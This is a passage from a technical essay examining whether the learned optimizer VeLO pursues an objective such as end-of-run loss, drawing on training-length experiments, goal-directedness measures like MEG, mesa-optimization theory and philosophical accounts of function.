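| Full reset | VeLO starts afresh, with the second run's length as the stated length | Second worst overall |
| Reset steps | VeLO keeps its memory; the count returns to zero and the stated length becomes that of the second run | Best continuation in 25% |
| Increase steps | VeLO keeps its memory and its count; the stated length rises to the combined total | Best continuation in 49% |
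| Single run | There is no join | Best overall in 38%; better than "increase steps" in 54% |

Under naïve continue, the loss tended to climb slowly after the stated end of training. This looks more like a schedule that has run out than a system aimed at a low loss, which could have done better by leaving the finished model unchanged.

The clock inputs could also explain the failure, however. Two of them are $\tanh(10(t/T - 1))$ and $\tanh(10(t/T - 1.1))$, where $t$ is the current step and $T$ the stated length. In meta-training, $t$ never exceeded $T$, so these inputs never rose above 0 and −0.76. In a run that goes 20% past its stated length, they reach 0.96 and 0.76. Even an optimizer that aimed at a low loss could fail when given input values it never received in meta-training.

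After the full reset, the loss often jumped at the start of the second run, then recovered slowly and only in part. A similar jump occurred when VeLO took over a model that another optimizer had partly trained. Every run in meta-training had started from random weights, so VeLO may have learned early updates that suit a randomly initialized model but damage a trained one. An optimizer aimed at the end-of-run loss might raise the loss temporarily, but the incomplete recovery suggests that doing so here didn't lower the final loss.

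Raising the stated length worked best, as both explanations predict. An optimizer with an aim would prepare for the later end, and one following a schedule would return to an earlier point on its curve.

### A test with a false end

A cleaner experiment would compare runs that stop at the same step but have different stated lengths. For example, every run could stop at step 5,000, with stated lengths of 5,000, 5,500, 6,000 and 10,000. VeLO receives the stated length but not the actual stopping step, so its updates before the stop would be the same as in a run that continued to the stated length. No run would go past its stated end, so the clock inputs would stay within the range that VeLO had in meta-training.

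If VeLO is good at preparing for the end of training it is told to expect, then in a 5,000-step run it should reach the lowest final loss when told the true length. If it regularly did better when told 5,500, it would be timing its step-size cuts badly for its supposed target. It could still be pursuing that target poorly, but the simpler description would be that it follows a learned step-size curve.

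Rezk and colleagues did something close to this when they compared giving VeLO the true training length with giving it a length 25% shorter. The shorter length worked better on the click-prediction task, so stating the true length is not always best. But for an image classifier trained on ImageNet, the final training loss was 0.086 with the true length and 0.145 with the shorter one. These models were much larger than most in VeLO's meta-training, so the click-prediction result may only reflect how badly VeLO generalizes to them.

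Changing the gradient noise would separate the two explanations better, because cutting step sizes late in a run helps mainly when gradients are noisy, as Wu and colleagues showed with their model. One could use VeLO to train the same small model twice, telling it the same run length each time, once with small batches and once with the whole dataset at every step. VeLO should cut its step sizes much less in the run without noise if it aims at the end-of-run loss, and by about as much in both runs if it follows a fixed schedule. It could in principle tell the two runs apart, because its running averages of the gradient and squared gradient carry information about noise.

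The result might fall in between, with a schedule that responds partly to noise. If VeLO's schedule adjusted to noise, curvature and unexpected setbacks, always in the direction that lowered the final loss, it isn't clear what disagreement about its behaviour would remain.

### When the user supplies the schedule

A late drop in step size proves little by itself about a learned optimizer's objective, because the drop may come from a schedule the user supplies, as it does with Celo2. In Moudgil and colleagues' language-model runs, the learning rate rose over the first 5% of steps and then followed a cosine curve down to zero.

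Celo2's network has no input that tracks progress through a training run. Even with one, it could not shrink its updates near the end, whatever weights meta-training had given it, because the code rescales its output for each tensor to a standard size before multiplying it by the user's learning rate. The network could change only the direction of those updates. If the loss drops late in a run because the steps have shrunk, the cosine learning-rate schedule is responsible.

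Celo2 with a cosine schedule could look as well prepared for the end of a run as VeLO does. Celo2's learned part has no information about when the run will end, so the end-of-run loss is a poor candidate for its objective. The apparent aim comes from the schedule, a formula that a person wrote, and VeLO might simply have learned an equivalent formula.

Reaching a low final loss doesn't show that an optimizer is aiming for it either. When Moudgil and colleagues trained a vision transformer on ImageNet for 50,000 steps, Celo2 reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps, even though Celo2 was meta-trained on average loss. They attribute VeLO's more unusual path through training to its being meta-trained on final loss. They may be right, but the path alone doesn't establish what caused it.

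### Every downhill step is steepest descent in some geometry

VeLO's updates usually lower the training loss, but that alone doesn't show that the loss is VeLO's objective. Any update that lowers a loss can be described as an elaborate form of gradient descent with that loss as its objective.

Let $g$ be the gradient of a loss and $d$ an update to the weights. For a small update, the loss changes by about $g^\top d$, so it falls when $g^\top d < 0$. Plain gradient descent uses $d = -g$. More general methods use $d = -Mg$, where $M$ is symmetric and positive definite, meaning $x^\top M x > 0$ for every nonzero $x$. Choosing $M$ amounts to choosing how to measure distance between weight settings. If the squared length of a step $x$ is $x^\top M^{-1} x$, then $-Mg$ is the direction in which the loss falls fastest per unit of length.

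Now take any downhill update $d$, from any source, and define

$$M = \frac{d\,d^\top}{-g^\top d} + I - \frac{g\,g^\top}{g^\top g}$$

Multiplying by $g$ gives $Mg = -d + g - g = -d$, so $d = -Mg$ as required. To check that $M$ is positive definite, take any nonzero $x$:

$$x^\top M x = \frac{(d^\top x)^2}{-g^\top d} + \left(\lVert x \rVert^2 - \frac{(g^\top x)^2}{\lVert g \rVert^2}\right)$$

Neither part can be negative. The bracket is zero only when $x$ is a multiple of $g$, and in that case the first term is positive because $d^\top g$ isn't zero. The total is therefore always positive.

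For example, let $g = (1, 0)$ and $d = (-1, 5)$. The loss falls fastest to the left, but the update moves one unit left and five units up. Since $g^\top d = -1$,

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -5 \\ -5 & 25 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -5 \\ -5 & 26 \end{pmatrix}$$

and $-Mg = (-1, 5)$, as it should. In the geometry that $M$ defines, this update has length 1, while the plain step $(-1, 0)$ has length $\sqrt{26}$, or about 5.1. Both lower the loss by about the same amount, so the sideways update is the steeper of the two.

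*Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?* (Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov, 2024) proves this for a wide class of learning rules, using the inverse of the matrix above. The proof works for whichever loss one starts with. If the validation loss in the example has gradient $(1, -1)$, the same update lowers it too, and another matrix makes the update steepest descent on validation loss. Any update is downhill for half of all possible gradient directions. "VeLO performs steepest descent on the training loss" may therefore be true at a certain step, but the same claim would also be true of many other losses.

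The description becomes more informative if one limits the geometry. Shoji and colleagues show how distorted the geometry has to be. If $\psi$ is the angle between the update and the plain downhill direction, the ratio of the matrix's largest eigenvalue to its smallest must be at least

$$\frac{1 + |\sin\psi|}{1 - |\sin\psi|}$$

This is 1 for plain gradient descent and about 102 for the update in the example. One could also require the same matrix to work throughout a run, though most update rules would fail that test. Without a limit of this kind, one can choose a new matrix to fit every new step.

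VeLO's mid-run rises in loss seem to be an exception, since no positive definite matrix can turn a gradient into an uphill step. Shoji and colleagues handle temporary rises by averaging the loss over a window of $m$ steps. The average falls from one step to the next whenever the loss $m$ steps later is lower than the current loss. For example, losses of 10, 8, 9, 7, 8 and 6 rise twice, but the averages of neighbouring pairs fall every time, from 9 to 8.5, 8, 7.5 and 7. In a VeLO run with a long plateau, the window might have to extend to the late drop. The averaged loss would then depend heavily on updates VeLO hasn't made yet, so it can hardly explain why VeLO makes them.

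### Working back from behaviour to a reward

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) calls the objective that a system appears to optimize its behavioural objective. More formally, this is the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. The paper distinguishes it from the mesa-objective, which the system uses internally.

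Reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that maximizes a given reward, and inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would make given behaviour optimal. Such a reward always exists. Hubinger and colleagues point out that even a bottle cap has one, which is 1 for doing what the bottle cap does and 0 for anything else. VeLO likewise maximizes a reward that is 1 for producing exactly VeLO's updates, but this reward doesn't explain VeLO's behaviour, even though it fits it perfectly.

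Even excluding trivial rewards, more than one reward can fit an optimizer's behaviour. A constant reward makes all behaviour optimal, and doubling a reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged. *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (2026) gives a less obvious case. For any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, adding $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ leads to the same strategy, where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards.

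This matters for learned optimizers because it merges two targets that sound different. Suppose that one reward is $-\ell_N$, paid only at the last step, and that there is no discounting. Let $\Phi$ be minus the current loss, except at the end of the run, where it is zero. Adding the extra term turns the reward at every step into the fall in loss at that step, $\ell_t - \ell_{t+1}$. Over the run, these falls add up to

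$$(\ell_0 - \ell_1) + (\ell_1 - \ell_2) + \cdots + (\ell_{N-1} - \ell_N) = \ell_0 - \ell_N$$

An optimizer's immediate falls in loss add up to the starting loss $\ell_0$ minus the end-of-run loss. Since the optimizer cannot control $\ell_0$, maximizing the total of these falls would produce the same behaviour as minimizing the end-of-run loss. Pursuing immediate falls would lead to different behaviour only if the optimizer looked no further than the next step, and inverse reinforcement learning cannot recover that difference from the reward alone.

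Experiments can narrow the possible objectives. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the agent observes its whole environment, behaves optimally, generalizes perfectly, and acts in environments that the experimenter designs. They doubt that language-model agents meet these conditions. VeLO meets the last one unusually well, since anyone can design a training task and rerun it with identical starting weights and data. It fails the others because it receives only summary statistics of training, is not optimal even on familiar tasks, and makes poor updates on very large models.

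Designed environments can reveal tendencies that success at the original task does not show. In grid-world experiments by Arghal and colleagues, a language-model agent reliably fetched a key when a locked door blocked the way to its goal. When the team removed the door but left the key, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards it. Training VeLO without gradient noise would be a similar test, because it would remove the usual reason for a late cut in step size and show whether the cut remains.

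Even good experiments may not settle how an optimizer will behave in new environments. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives limits on how well an agent's behaviour in new environments can be predicted from its observed behaviour alone. These limits apply even if one assumes that an internal model of the world guides the agent, which is a generous assumption for VeLO.

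### Scoring a candidate objective

One can also start with a candidate objective and measure how well it predicts behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score for this called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it.

To compute MEG for a utility function $U$, one first works out how agents with that goal and varying levels of skill would behave. In a single decision, such an agent chooses each option with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta \times \text{expected utility})$. At $\beta = 0$ it chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows it chooses the best option more and more reliably. The score uses whichever $\beta$ predicts the real behaviour best, and measures the improvement over random guessing:

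$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_D \left(\log \pi_\beta(D) - \log \frac{1}{n}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the system's actual behaviour, the sum runs over its decisions $D$, $\pi_\beta(D)$ is the predicted probability of the option it took, and $n$ is the number of options. For sequential decisions, the calculation also accounts for the effects of later choices.

MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives that choice a probability of 0.8. The average log probability of the mouse's choices is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so its MEG for obtaining cheese is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

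A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because $\beta$ can be negative. This would be a problem when comparing an optimizer's candidate targets. If one update lowers the loss now and the only alternative leads to a lower loss at the end, any preference between them gives the same score to both targets, the current loss and the final loss. As a simple remedy, MacDermott and colleagues mention making the score negative when the system does worse than random on the utility in question.

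### Comparing the candidates for a learned optimizer

Suppose an optimizer can only choose between large and small steps, and the candidate objectives favour the following choices. "Fixed schedule" stands for a proxy that rewards large steps early and small ones late.

| Moment in training | End-of-run loss | Next-step loss | Fixed schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, noisy gradients | Large | Small | Large |
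| Late, noisy gradients | Small | Small | Small |
| Late, no noise | Large | Large | Small |

Let the favoured choice be worth +1 and the other −1. In noisy runs, the optimizer takes large steps early 90% of the time and small steps late 90% of the time. Without noise, it might cut its step size late in 90% of cases anyway, or keep it large in 90% of cases. If all the moments included are equally common, the signed MEG scores per decision are:

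| Candidate | Noisy runs only | All three moments, step size cut anyway | All three moments, step size kept large |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-of-run loss | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| Next-step loss | 0 | −0.04 | 0.04 |
| Fixed schedule | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.04 |

In noisy runs alone, MEG rules out the next-step loss but does not distinguish the end-of-run loss from the schedule. The published evidence on VeLO leaves roughly the same ambiguity. MEG does distinguish the two objectives when runs without noise are included.

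The schedule's score is somewhat suspect, because a reward for following a habit will always predict that habit well. MacDermott and colleagues note that every deterministic system gets the maximum score for some utility function defined over its own actions. They therefore suggest leaving a system's actions out of the utility function, or penalizing complicated utility functions.

Some candidate objectives would get the same score however many tests were made within a run, because multiplying a utility by a nonzero number or adding a constant to it doesn't change its MEG. Within the current run, a meta-objective that averages the loss over $K$ runs, including this one, equals the current loss divided by $K$, plus a constant for the other runs, so it gets the same score as the current loss. The two scores can differ only on a task outside the average. A system scores zero for anything it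 cannot affect, so on such a task the meta-objective, taken literally, scores zero, while the current loss may still score well. The end-of-run loss and the total of the immediate falls in loss also tie, because they differ only by a constant and a change of sign.

MacDermott and colleagues also prove a result that makes it hard to tell whether an optimizer's behaviour is directed towards the final weights or towards what those weights achieve. On a given task, VeLO's updates can affect validation loss only through the model's final weights. If any utility over each is allowed, VeLO's behaviour must then appear at least as directed towards the final weights as towards validation loss. A high score for reaching certain weights therefore leaves open whether they were the target because they give low training loss, because they give low validation loss or because they are small.

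The choice of tasks would matter too. In one of their experiments, an agent crossed a windy four-by-ten grid to reach a goal while avoiding a cliff. As the goal area grew from one square to four, the agent's score for reaching it fell, although the agent still behaved optimally. Success on an easy task is weak evidence of an aim because many kinds of behaviour succeed. Likewise, if almost any update rule reached the same final loss on a training task, VeLO's result on that task would be weak evidence about its objective.

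### What the score leaves out

Nobody could compute MEG for VeLO as it stands. VeLO chooses an update for every weight at every step, and computing MEG would require predicting how an agent with each candidate goal would make all those choices. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation may be intractable even in much smaller problems. A practical version would have to use a tiny model and consider only something like the overall step size.

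A low score can also reflect a lack of skill. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a different measure that accounts for ability by comparing an agent's performance with what it could achieve by fully using its capabilities. Full use scores 1 and random performance scores 0. An agent that is bad at measuring blocks may build a poor tower and still score 1 if it did as well as its measuring allowed. This measure could help interpret VeLO's weak results on very large models, but researchers would first have to measure VeLO's relevant abilities separately. With a language model, they can test measuring and stacking as separate tasks, but it isn't obvious what the relevant abilities are for VeLO.

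*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* makes a more basic objection to MEG. If there is no cheese in the maze, every path is equally good for a mouse that seeks cheese, so random wandering looks the same as pursuit. MEG gives such a mouse a score of zero, but no behaviour could score higher there, so the zero doesn't show that the mouse has no interest in cheese. The paper also argues that the calculations become unmanageable when several agents respond to one another. This matters less for VeLO, which usually trains a model on fixed data with no other agents.

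The paper concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, and that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. Someone who shares Dennett's view could accept most of this, since on that view a good fit is what justifies talk of goals. If a goal must instead be part of the mechanism that produces the updates, even a perfect score for the end-of-run loss would leave open whether the optimizer pursues that loss.

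## What its internal workings show about its objective

Two optimizers can produce the same update in different ways. One might generate several possible updates, predict the final loss each would lead to, and output the one with the lowest predicted loss. Another might compute the same update from a learned formula, without predicting anything. On one influential view, only the first optimizer has an objective.

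### Search with an objective inside

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal structure, as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". A planning algorithm meets this definition, but an image classifier generally doesn't, because it produces a label without searching, even though training selected it for low error. The mesa-objective is the criterion that a learned optimizer actually uses to choose between its possible outputs, so a system that doesn't search has no mesa-objective, however well it performs.

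A learned optimizer outputs updates, so its mesa-objective would have to score updates. The meta-objective $L$ scores settings of $\theta$, so VeLO couldn't use it directly to score updates. At most, VeLO could use something related, such as the end-of-run loss it predicts for each update.

Hubinger and colleagues set learned optimizers aside. They call the process that produces them "meta-optimization", because the task is itself optimization. Their concern is mesa-optimization, in which the task can be anything, such as a game, and training produces a model that searches because searching helps. In a footnote, they still cite Andrychowicz and colleagues, who trained a recurrent network to update another network's weights in 2016. They take this as evidence that recurrent networks can learn optimization algorithms, and suggest that a planning agent might therefore learn its internal optimization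 steps instead of having them built in.

That evidence shows that a network can do the job of a handwritten update rule, but not that the network searches, since SGD does the same job without comparing possible updates. Hubinger and colleagues also concede that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, which makes it hard to tell whether a given model is one.

### Whose search is an inner run?

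VeLO computes one update per step and has no built-in way to compare alternatives. The LSTM mixes several sets of weights from its bank, but no part of the code estimates the loss each set would lead to.

A whole inner run looks more like a search. It moves through a sequence of weights, $\phi^0, \phi^1, \ldots, \phi^N$, and usually ends at a much lower loss. Hubinger and colleagues count ordinary learning algorithms as optimizers because these algorithms search through a model's possible weights and improve them according to some objective, and a run with VeLO qualifies for the same reason.

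But this search belongs to the whole training program, which includes the user's loss function, the data and the code that computes gradients. The represented objective is the user's loss, which is outside VeLO. If the user replaced VeLO with SGD, the search would still have the same objective. We therefore learn nothing about VeLO in particular from the fact that the program searches for a low inner task loss.

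VeLO also has no obvious way of keeping good options and rejecting bad ones. A simple random search stores the best weights so far and returns to them if a new attempt is worse, whereas VeLO continues from the current weights. It keeps a running minimum of the smoothed loss, so it has some record of whether training was going better earlier. But it doesn't store the weights that produced the minimum, and the run ends with the last weights even if earlier ones were better. Explicit comparison took place only in meta-training, between perturbed copies of VeLO.

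Could meta-training have produced a search inside the LSTM? Hubinger and colleagues give a simple model that seems to favour this. Suppose that training can do a total amount $P$ of optimization, and that there are $n$ kinds of task, each requiring a different strategy. Let $x$ be the optimization that the learned system does for itself on each task, and $f(x)$ the cost of producing a system that can do it. Training divides the remainder among the tasks, so each one gets

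$$\frac{P-f(x)}{n} + x$$

If $f(x)=x^2$, for example, the best value of $x$ is $n/2$, as long as $P$ is large enough to allow it. More varied tasks then favour systems that do more of the optimization themselves. VeLO's meta-training tasks varied widely.

However, an inner run already contains optimization tailored to the current task, because the training program computes a new gradient of the user's loss at every step. VeLO can adapt to unfamiliar tasks by using that gradient well, without searching internally. Hubinger and colleagues also expect limits on computing time to discourage internal search, and memory to encourage it. VeLO has a memory but can use it in only one pass per step. Their model therefore gives little reason to expect a search inside VeLO.

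### Selection and control

Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019), a response to this definition, argues that people use "optimization" for two things. A selection process tries options, gets feedback on each, and outputs one. A control process has only one attempt. A heat-seeking missile, for example, uses its sensors to adjust its course, and each adjustment affects where it can go next. If it does this entirely with formulas, it would have no goal under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, even if it carried a model of where its target was.

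| | Selection | Control | Inner run with VeLO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Can try any of them at any time | One path, on which each move affects the next | One path through the model's weights |
| Feedback | An evaluation of each option | Partial signs along the way | Gradient and loss on one batch per step |
| What matters | Only the final output | Every step | Only the final loss, as scored in meta-training |

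VeLO resembles a controller in most respects, although its meta-training score depended only on the end of the run. Demski classes SGD as selection, but also points out that a good search algorithm has to choose what to try next. Each try takes computing time, so this choice is a control problem. Whatever the search's target is, the controller's target is to "find that target, quickly". This suggests that in an inner run, the training program searches for weights with a low loss, while VeLO controls the search.

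A controller can have a target without storing it anywhere. Ordinary thermostats store a temperature, but Demski imagines more complex ones in which many sensors and corrections work together and no single part represents the target. Plants seem to work this way. If VeLO is a controller, failing to find an objective inside it would be good evidence that it has no mesa-objective, but much weaker evidence that it has no target.

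### Speed as a target

The end-of-run target is the lowest loss after a fixed number of steps, while a speed target is to reach a fixed loss in the fewest steps. Let $m(N)$ be the lowest loss that any sequence of updates could reach in $N$ steps on a certain task, and suppose that one more step always makes a lower loss possible. A run that reaches $m(N)$ in $N$ steps is then also the fastest route to that loss, because a shorter route would contradict the assumption. A perfect optimizer for either target would therefore be perfect for the other, provided that the run length and the target loss matched.

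Metz and colleagues use this relationship when they report VeLO's results. They selected VeLO for low final loss but describe it as fast, judging its speed by how long Adam takes to reach the same loss. On about half of their 83 benchmark tasks, Adam with a tuned learning rate would need more than 40,000 steps to reach the loss VeLO reached in 10,000.

VeLO's inputs fit the objective of a low loss at the end of the run better than that of reaching a target loss. VeLO receives the planned number of steps but no target loss, and its loss inputs show the loss's trend but not its value, so they can't indicate whether the loss has reached, say, 0.5. Its meta-training score also wasn't any better for a 10,000-step run that reached its final loss at step 6,000.

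"Quickly" could instead mean reaching every level of loss as early as possible. This is nearly the same as having a low average loss. If the loss is never negative, then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ell_t = \int_0^\infty \left(\text{number of steps at which } \ell_t > c\right) dc$$

A step with a loss of 3 is above every level $c$ from 0 to 3, so it adds 3 to both sides. Suppose one run has losses of 4, 2, 2 and 2, which total 10, and another has losses of 4, 4, 3 and 1, which total 12. The first run gets down to 3 and 2 sooner, but only the second reaches 1. Selection for average loss therefore favours the first run, although VeLO's score favours the second because it ends at 1.

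Speed in this broader sense is a reasonable candidate for the objective of optimizers selected on average loss, such as Celo2, but a poor one for VeLO, which in long runs delays reductions in loss that it could have made much earlier.

### Taking small optimizers apart

*Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms* (Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues, 2020) looks for the mechanisms inside four learned optimizers, each a small recurrent network trained for a single task. The tasks were linear regression, minimizing the Rosenbrock function (a two-variable test function with a curved valley), separating two crescents of points with a network of 8,577 weights, and classifying MNIST digits with a network of 82,250 weights. The team scored the optimizers on average loss over complete 200-step runs. All four beat Adam and two other standard optimizers on this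 measure, even though the team had tried 2,500 settings for each standard optimizer on each task.

These learned optimizers process every weight separately and receive only its gradient. Their internal state changes from step to step, but in any given state the update depends only on the gradient, so the update can be plotted against the gradient. For SGD, the plot is a straight line whose slope is the learning rate. Momentum, which carries part of earlier updates forward, shifts the line up or down. Gradient clipping, which limits the effect of very large gradients, flattens its ends.

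The team also searched for fixed points, which are states that stay the same as long as the gradient does. Near a fixed point, the network is approximately linear, and its state separates into independent components that follow

$$v_j^{k+1} = \beta_j v_j^k + \alpha_j g + \text{constant}$$

Here $k$ counts steps, $g$ is the gradient, and $\beta_j$ determines how long component $j$ retains past gradients. Apart from the constant, this is the formula for momentum.

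All four optimizers had learned some form of momentum. They also flattened their response to large gradients, though this mattered much more on the Rosenbrock function than in linear regression. Repeated large gradients moved the internal state to a region where the slope was shallower, which lowered the learning rate. Adam has a similar effect but uses a different mechanism, dividing by the recent size of the gradient.

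The optimizers for linear regression and MNIST had also learned a schedule. When the team set the gradient to zero, the internal state kept changing, and the effective learning rate rose and then fell. Meta-training can therefore produce a warm-up and decay that needs no information about how training is going, which is relevant to interpreting VeLO's late drop in loss. The comparison is inexact because these optimizers always ran for 200 steps in meta-training and so could learn one fixed schedule, whereas VeLO's runs varied in length and its inputs include the fraction completed.

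The clearest result came from an earlier stage of training on linear regression, when the optimizer performed only as well as tuned momentum. A single component of its state had almost exactly the best learning rate and decay for momentum on that task. Running this component alone reproduced the whole network's behaviour nearly perfectly, so a hidden search could explain very little of what the network did. For the fully trained optimizers, Maheswaranathan and colleagues say they still lack a "holistic picture" of how the mechanisms fit together.

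### What a gradient reveals about the loss

An optimizer that receives only gradients can't represent the value of the loss, because adding 5 to the loss everywhere leaves every gradient unchanged. In very simple cases, it might represent how far the loss is above its minimum. For a parabola $\frac{1}{2}hx^2$, the gradient is $g=hx$ and the loss is $g^2/2h$. A gradient of 2 means a loss of 2 if the curvature $h$ is 1, but only 0.5 if $h$ is 4, so the optimizer can't determine the loss from one gradient alone. But an update of size $\Delta x$ changes the gradient by $h\,\Delta x$, so an optimizer with memory could estimate $h$ from two successive gradients and calculate the remaining loss.

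This doesn't extend to a network with thousands of weights. For a small step, the total change in loss is about

$$\sum_i g_i\,\Delta x_i$$

and each copy of the optimizer has the information for only one term, since the copies don't communicate. A copy could represent its own contribution to the next fall in loss, but no part of the system could represent the loss as a whole. The copies still lower it together. They fit Demski's idea of a controller without a stored target, and they are also a warning against inferring a represented objective from good results.

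VeLO doesn't have this limitation, because its LSTM copies share a signal and receive the trend of the whole loss. It could use this information to build a crude representation of progress, though it may not do so.

### Later work on mechanisms

*Symbolic Learning to Optimize* (2022) describes a way to distill a trained optimizer into a readable formula. Nobody could tell from the network whether its rule was simple until it was distilled. One rule was simple enough that shrinking the network improved its performance. A short formula that reproduced VeLO's updates would be strong evidence against an internal search. Failing to find one would be much weaker evidence for a search, because a rule can be complicated without comparing possible updates.

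Sobotka, Šimánek and Vašata (2023), in *Investigation into the Training Dynamics of Learned Optimizers*, studied weight changes that leave the loss unchanged. In many networks, one can double the weights going into a neuron and halve those coming out without changing the network's output. The gradient has no component in such a direction, so SGD hardly moves along it. The learned optimizer did move in these directions, especially in the first steps of a run, when its updates were largest. When they penalized these movements in meta-training, the optimizer became much slower.

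The optimizer makes moves that don't reduce the loss immediately but may lead somewhere steeper. These moves don't necessarily show foresight, since Lion, an optimizer that uses only the sign of an averaged gradient, makes similar ones without predicting anything. Sobotka and colleagues raise the possibility of foresight as a topic for future study. The penalty also grows in proportion to the size of an update, so it may have slowed the optimizer by favouring smaller steps. In two of the three types of network the researchers trained, the loss began to rise after about 500 steps, well past the 200-step limit in meta-training. The optimizer received only gradients, so it had no direct information that the loss was rising.

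Choi and colleagues altered their own optimizer, which computes each update from several averages of past gradients and learns what share to give each one. While it trained a small image classifier, they replaced the learned shares with equal ones after 5 or 15 updates but kept the overall scale. This increased the total training loss over the first 200 updates by 16.4% and 17.0%, respectively. When they also fixed the scale at 1, the increases were 37.0% and 71.5%.

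The learned shares therefore make a real difference to training. The optimizer calculates them from features such as the size of each stored gradient and its alignment with the current weights. Although the shares look a little like scores for competing options, the optimizer doesn't forecast a loss for each option, and it blends the stored gradients instead of choosing one. The experiment shows that the mechanism helps, but it could still be just a good habit.

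### Falsifying the loss reading

VeLO receives information about the loss, so researchers could test whether it uses that information as a measure of success. They would change only the loss values VeLO receives and keep the model, data and gradients the same. The false values would have to follow a different trend from the real loss, not just differ in level, for example by rising while the real loss falls.

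If the updates stayed the same, VeLO wouldn't be using the reading in that situation, and any objective it represented there would have to come from its other inputs. If they changed, the researchers would need to check that the new updates would lower the final loss if the false reading were true, such as smaller steps in response to apparent divergence. An unusual combination of inputs might also produce a meaningless response. This would be less likely if the false readings came from a real run of the same model with different starting weights.

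Even a sensible response would not show that VeLO plans ahead. Holding a match under a thermostat's sensor turns off the heating in a cold room, which shows that the sensor controls the heating, but not that the thermostat compares plans or even stores a forecast of the room's temperature. VeLO could likewise follow the rule "take smaller steps when the loss rises" without representing where the run will end.

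Better evidence of a represented target would be a signal inside the LSTM that tracked the expected final loss and influenced later updates. Being able to predict the final loss from the LSTM's state wouldn't be enough, because the state contains information about the loss trend and the time remaining whether or not VeLO uses it to pursue a target. Researchers would have to alter the signal directly to test whether it influences updates. If they made the expected loss look worse, VeLO should change its updates in a way that would correct the problem, across different tasks and at different points in a run.

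To show that VeLO has a mesa-objective in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, researchers would also have to find signals for at least two possible updates, and a score for each, within the computation for a single step. Swapping the scores should then make VeLO output the update it would otherwise have rejected.

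## What its selection history says about its objective

Biologists say that the heart is for pumping blood, although nothing inside a heart represents a target. Many philosophers base such statements on a trait's history rather than on how it works now. The same approach could be applied to VeLO, whose history is unusually well documented, even if a thorough search of its internals found nothing that represents a target.

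### What a trait is for

On the selected-effects theory, the function of a trait is the effect for which selection favoured it. *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (Garson, 2016) argues that this theory does three things an account of function should do. It separates functions from lucky accidents. A nose helps people breathe and also holds up their glasses, but only helping them breathe is its function. The theory also shows how a function can explain why a trait exists, as when biologists say that zebras have stripes because stripes deter biting flies. Finally, it allows for malfunction, since a broken arm still has functions that it can't perform.

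All of this applies to VeLO. It presumably shrinks its updates late in a run because versions that did so finished at lower losses in meta-training. Its good validation loss on ImageNet looks accidental, because its scores didn't include validation loss. And when a run with VeLO diverges, we can say that VeLO failed at something, not just that the loss went up.

The traditional theory gives functions only to things that reproduce or have copies. Garson considers this restriction arbitrary and proposes a generalized version, in which a trait can also get a function by lasting longer than its rivals in a population. In a newborn rat, for example, several motor neurons connect to each muscle fibre, and two weeks later only one still does. The surviving connection's function is whatever it did that made it outlast the others. Neurons that fire together often become more strongly connected (Hebb's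 rule), but Garson says this strengthening creates no new function unless there is also selection.

### Whether adjusting one set of weights is selection

Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, but nobody thinks their hardness is for resisting waves. Garson first explained this by saying that the rocks don't affect one another's survival and so don't form a population. Critics then imagined rocks grinding each other down in a tumbler. In a later paper, Garson therefore tightened the definition of a population to individuals of the same type that affect one another's prospects through their use of shared resources.

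VeLO's meta-training fits this definition awkwardly. It repeatedly adjusted one set of weights, $\theta$, using evolution strategies, which compare randomly perturbed copies of $\theta$. The copies are of the same type, and each comparison moves $\theta$ towards the better copy in a pair and away from the other. But each copy trains its own model, so it's hard to say what resource they share, and every copy is discarded after the comparison. The next $\theta$ comes from averaging the moves from many comparisons.

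The experiment in which ten learned optimizers trained one another is a much clearer case of selection, because the team repeatedly compared two of them and kept the better one. VeLO's designers occasionally did something similar. For example, they abandoned a version that had started to diverge and returned to an earlier checkpoint.

Garson's treatment of learning suggests that variations of $\theta$ could count as a population. An infant may learn that a piercing cry brings its father more reliably than a softer one, and Garson thinks this is enough to give the piercing cry a new function. The competing cries all belong to one infant. Meta-training likewise tries variations on one optimizer and strengthens those that score well. However, Garson intends the theory for biological functions, not for those of artifacts.

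Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, describes selection without a population. If a lock with 23 lettered wheels opens on one phrase, someone who spins every wheel once a second would need about $10^{25}$ years to find it. If each wheel stays fixed once it is correct, the search takes about ten minutes, even if the wheels must be solved in order. There is only one lock, and nothing reproduces. Arthur calls this cumulative selection and gives three conditions for it: features vary randomly, some states last longer than others, and a state lasts about as long as the states just before it.

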